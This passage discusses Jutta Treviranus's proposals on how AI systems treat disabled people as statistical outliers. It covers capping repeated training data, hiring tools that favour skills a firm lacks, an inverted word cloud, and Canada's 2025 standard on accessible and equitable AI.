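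Her account of the problem has spread further than her proposed solution. Trewin's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* cites a 2017 radio interview with Treviranus and calls for methods that "recognize and handle outliers". Verfassungsblog quotes a similar warning from 2019 by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data include them.

The paper that Treviranus wrote with Trewin and colleagues in 2019 comes closest to the lawnmower's purpose. It warns developers not to let data from "normative" populations completely subsume data about disabled people. But it suggests boosting the representation of disabled people, adjusting for bias against particular groups, or flagging gaps in the data. Boosting can have the same effect on relative weight as a cap. With 10 rare records and 990 common ones, counting each rare record ten times gives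 the same proportions as cutting the common ones to 99. The practical difference is whether somebody has to identify the rare cases, as boosting requires, or the common ones, as a cap does.

Trewin and colleagues also recommend a manual override for outliers when a model is unreliable, and other researchers took up this proposal. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) discusses it together with the option of sending people to models that work better for their group. Trewin and colleagues had warned that the second option can be an "ethical minefield". They wrote that detecting a stutter to choose a better speech recognizer may be acceptable, but using the same detector to assess a job applicant could be illegal.

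*Centering the Margins* (2023) uses outliers to audit models that detect toxic language. It finds that comparing outliers with everyone else consistently reveals a lot about where a model performs unequally. Such an audit could show whether a cap on repeated data had worked, but it doesn't change the training data.

### Objections to repairing the data

There is no known published criticism of the lawnmower itself, but Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes make arguments about data repair in general that apply to it. In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, they object that better data and better handling of outliers leave the purpose of a system unquestioned. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Existing diagnoses under-represent girls and some ethnic groups, so a more varied data set might help the software recognize more autistic children. But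 Bennett and Keyes argue that an early diagnosis can do harm, for instance by exposing a child to damaging therapies, and that the software would strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic. Capping repeated data might make such software more accurate, but it would not address either objection.

Goethe-Institut's *On Being an Outlier* is blunter, arguing that no "data doctoring" can help while people ask AI "eugenicist questions". That argument is too sweeping for a vehicle at an intersection, which needs some way to decide whether to stop. It works better against systems that rank people by how closely they match an ideal, and Treviranus now makes much the same complaint. In her 2024 article, she accused current AI of spreading "a very seductive form of digital eugenics".

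### Hiring tools that look for missing skills

The same article says that her centre was studying how to "invert AI to favour, serve and optimize difference", but it does not mention the lawnmower. Treviranus does not mention it in the August 2026 This is HCD podcast either. When the host, Hyun Song, asked how to correct the models in the wheelchair test if adding data does not work, she talked about hiring. Her W3C talk is her latest known description of the lawnmower, but she is not known to have abandoned the idea.

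Hiring tools often learn what a company's successful employees have in common and then look for applicants who resemble them. Whittaker and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sold video-interviewing software, built such profiles from workers its clients had rewarded and promoted. In 2019 its software judged applicants partly by their speech, tone of voice and facial movements. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a deaf person who is the first to apply to an organization through a sign language interpreter. A model trained on the current workforce will probably screen that person out.

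Treviranus proposes searching the same applications for skills that the organization lacks. She calls this a change from data exploitation to data exploration, and expects it to produce a workforce that can adapt when conditions change. The Developer's *Design by AI* reports that her team also tried the method for academic admissions, but gives no results.

She does not explain how the tool scores applicants. A simple version (not hers) could count only the useful skills that no current employee has. Suppose a firm wants ten skills and its staff have eight of them. One applicant has the same eight, and another has five of those eight plus one that the staff lack. If applicants are scored on resemblance to current staff, the first wins by eight to five. Under the inverted tool, the second wins by one to zero. If the firm hires the second applicant, the next person with the same rare skill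 gets no point for it, because the team now has it. This is like a cap of one on each of the team's skills, since each skill counts once however many people have it.

With a cap on the training data, the model would still look for people who resemble successful employees, but it would give more weight to the unusual ones. Unlike a cap, the inverted tool can work even if the firm has never employed anyone like the deaf applicant, because it favors what is missing from the firm's records.

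It needs a list of useful skills and a minimum standard for the job, or it could favour people whose differences are irrelevant. It does not help a disabled applicant who has ordinary skills but an unusual way of speaking, and it could misread that person's interview just as an ordinary tool might. It also cannot replace the lawnmower in a vehicle, which has no pool of candidates to choose from and must predict what one particular person will do.

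### The inverted word cloud

A word cloud shows a group's answers to a question, with the most frequent answers largest and in the middle. Treviranus told This is HCD that people notice the popular answers and add to them, while minority answers disappear. So We Count made an inverted word cloud, which moves rare answers to the middle and enlarges them. The centre released it as open-source software.

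Suppose 40 people say what would improve a meeting. Twenty-five answer "shorter", twelve "cheaper", two "captions" and one "quiet room". In an ordinary word cloud, where size is proportional to frequency, "shorter" is 25 times as large as "quiet room". One way to invert the cloud is to divide by frequency, which makes "quiet room" 25 times as large as "shorter". This goes further than the lawnmower, which with a cap of one would make all four answers the same size. When people copy the largest answer in an ordinary cloud, it grows, but in the inverted cloud it shrinks and makes room for another.

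The inverted cloud changes what people see before they decide, but it doesn't train a model or make decisions itself. Treviranus presents it as a way to make people question their habit of looking first at whatever is most popular. People can ignore a misspelling or a joke that the cloud enlarges, whereas a model trained on capped data may learn from it. The cloud doesn't show how much an answer matters, since one person's trivial request appears as large as another's essential one.

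### Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI

Treviranus's most detailed proposals since the lawnmower are in a standard written by a committee she chaired. According to OCAD University, the standard was released on 3 December 2025. Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation, which had reported Treviranus's filtering trial in 2019, also sat on the committee. Organizations can use the standard in whole or in part, according to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*. It is voluntary, but Treviranus hopes it will become regulation.

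Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. It distinguishes this harm from biased data and states that proportional representation cannot fix it. The definition includes Treviranus's claim that statistical reasoning is "inaccurate or wrong" for people who are not average, but omits the exceptions found in experiments on rare examples.

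The standard's main remedy is a right to refuse AI-assisted decisions. Organizations that follow it must not subject disabled people to these decisions without their informed consent, their understanding and an equivalent alternative, comparable in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. People can ask for a human to make the decision, or to supervise the AI and make the final decision. The human must have expertise in the needs of people with disabilities, which matters because strangers in the street also misjudge Treviranus's friend. Organizations must offer a choice to clients, employees and others affected, which should spare people from having to disclose a disability.

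Staff must also be able to recognize when fairness requires keeping some outliers out of AI-assisted decisions. An organization considering AI as an aid for a disabled person must assess possible inequities with that person. A deaf person, for example, must be free to choose a human interpreter over an AI one.

No clause requires a cap, down-weighting or any other particular treatment of common data. Organizations must ensure that training data neither under-represent nor misrepresent disabled people, and must tune their systems to perform comparably for them. A developer could use a cap to meet the tuning requirement, but would still have to ask for consent and offer alternatives. The omission of a cap is not evidence that the committee rejected it. According to the introduction, precise technical rules would not suit the diversity of disabled people or keep pace with AI, and more precise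 guidance will follow.

The standard does limit where organizations may use a data set. Its example is a set of face images from 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities, recorded in a laboratory. An airline could use it to help flight attendants check passport photos if staff can also identify passengers themselves without delay. Using it to control entry to a building would be inappropriate if there were no human oversight or other way in. A cap would give the unusual faces more weight in both cases, whereas this rule limits use based on what happens to people the system fails to recognize.

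However, consent offers little protection in the case that first alarmed Treviranus, because a pedestrian cannot opt out of an approaching vehicle's decisions. Her friend's safety would depend on the requirements for comparable performance, testing and monitoring, and developers would still need a technical way to meet them.

The privacy rules create another difficulty. Organizations must anonymize data so strongly that no one can be re-identified, but the standard notes that data about disabled people are highly distinctive and easy to trace to individuals. A developer might find it easiest to leave out the most unusual people, which would conflict with the rule against under-representation.

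### Who decides whether to use AI

At the end of the podcast, Song asked Treviranus for one thing that listeners could do. She declined to name just one, because she thinks looking for a single answer gets in the way of solving the problem. Her suggestions included designing systems with the people they will affect, monitoring harms, setting benchmarks for fairer AI and questioning whether AI is the right tool. She wants that last question settled before anyone automates a process, because automation makes it harder to rethink what the process is for. Settling it first partly answers Bennett and Keyes's objection, which a cap on repeated data does not address.

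Treviranus wants people who face barriers to help frame the problem, decide whether to use AI, build and monitor the system, and say when to stop using it. Her design method, the "virtuous tornado", follows the same principle. According to The Developer, designers start with people who cannot use a system or have difficulty with it, and expand the design to meet their needs. In each round they ask who is still missing and bring those people in, so they can discover needs that nobody has recorded, which a cap on repeated data cannot do.

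The standard turns much of this into requirements. Disabled people must be able to take part in every role, from creating data sets to governing AI, so the tools for that work must be accessible. Organizations must seek disabled people's input from the moment they consider using AI, actively involve those affected in impact assessments, and pay disabled people or their organizations fairly for testing systems. They must also keep a public registry of harms that covers even low-impact decisions. Treviranus argues that people who rely on statistical tests dismiss harms to very small minorities as anecdotes, and that many minor decisions against the same person can add up to serious harm.

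The standard requires organizations to set the limits of acceptable risk together with national disability organizations. If a system no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, they must stop using it until they fix it. But the standard does not give disabled people a veto over introducing AI. An organization that met the other requirements could hear their objections and still go ahead.
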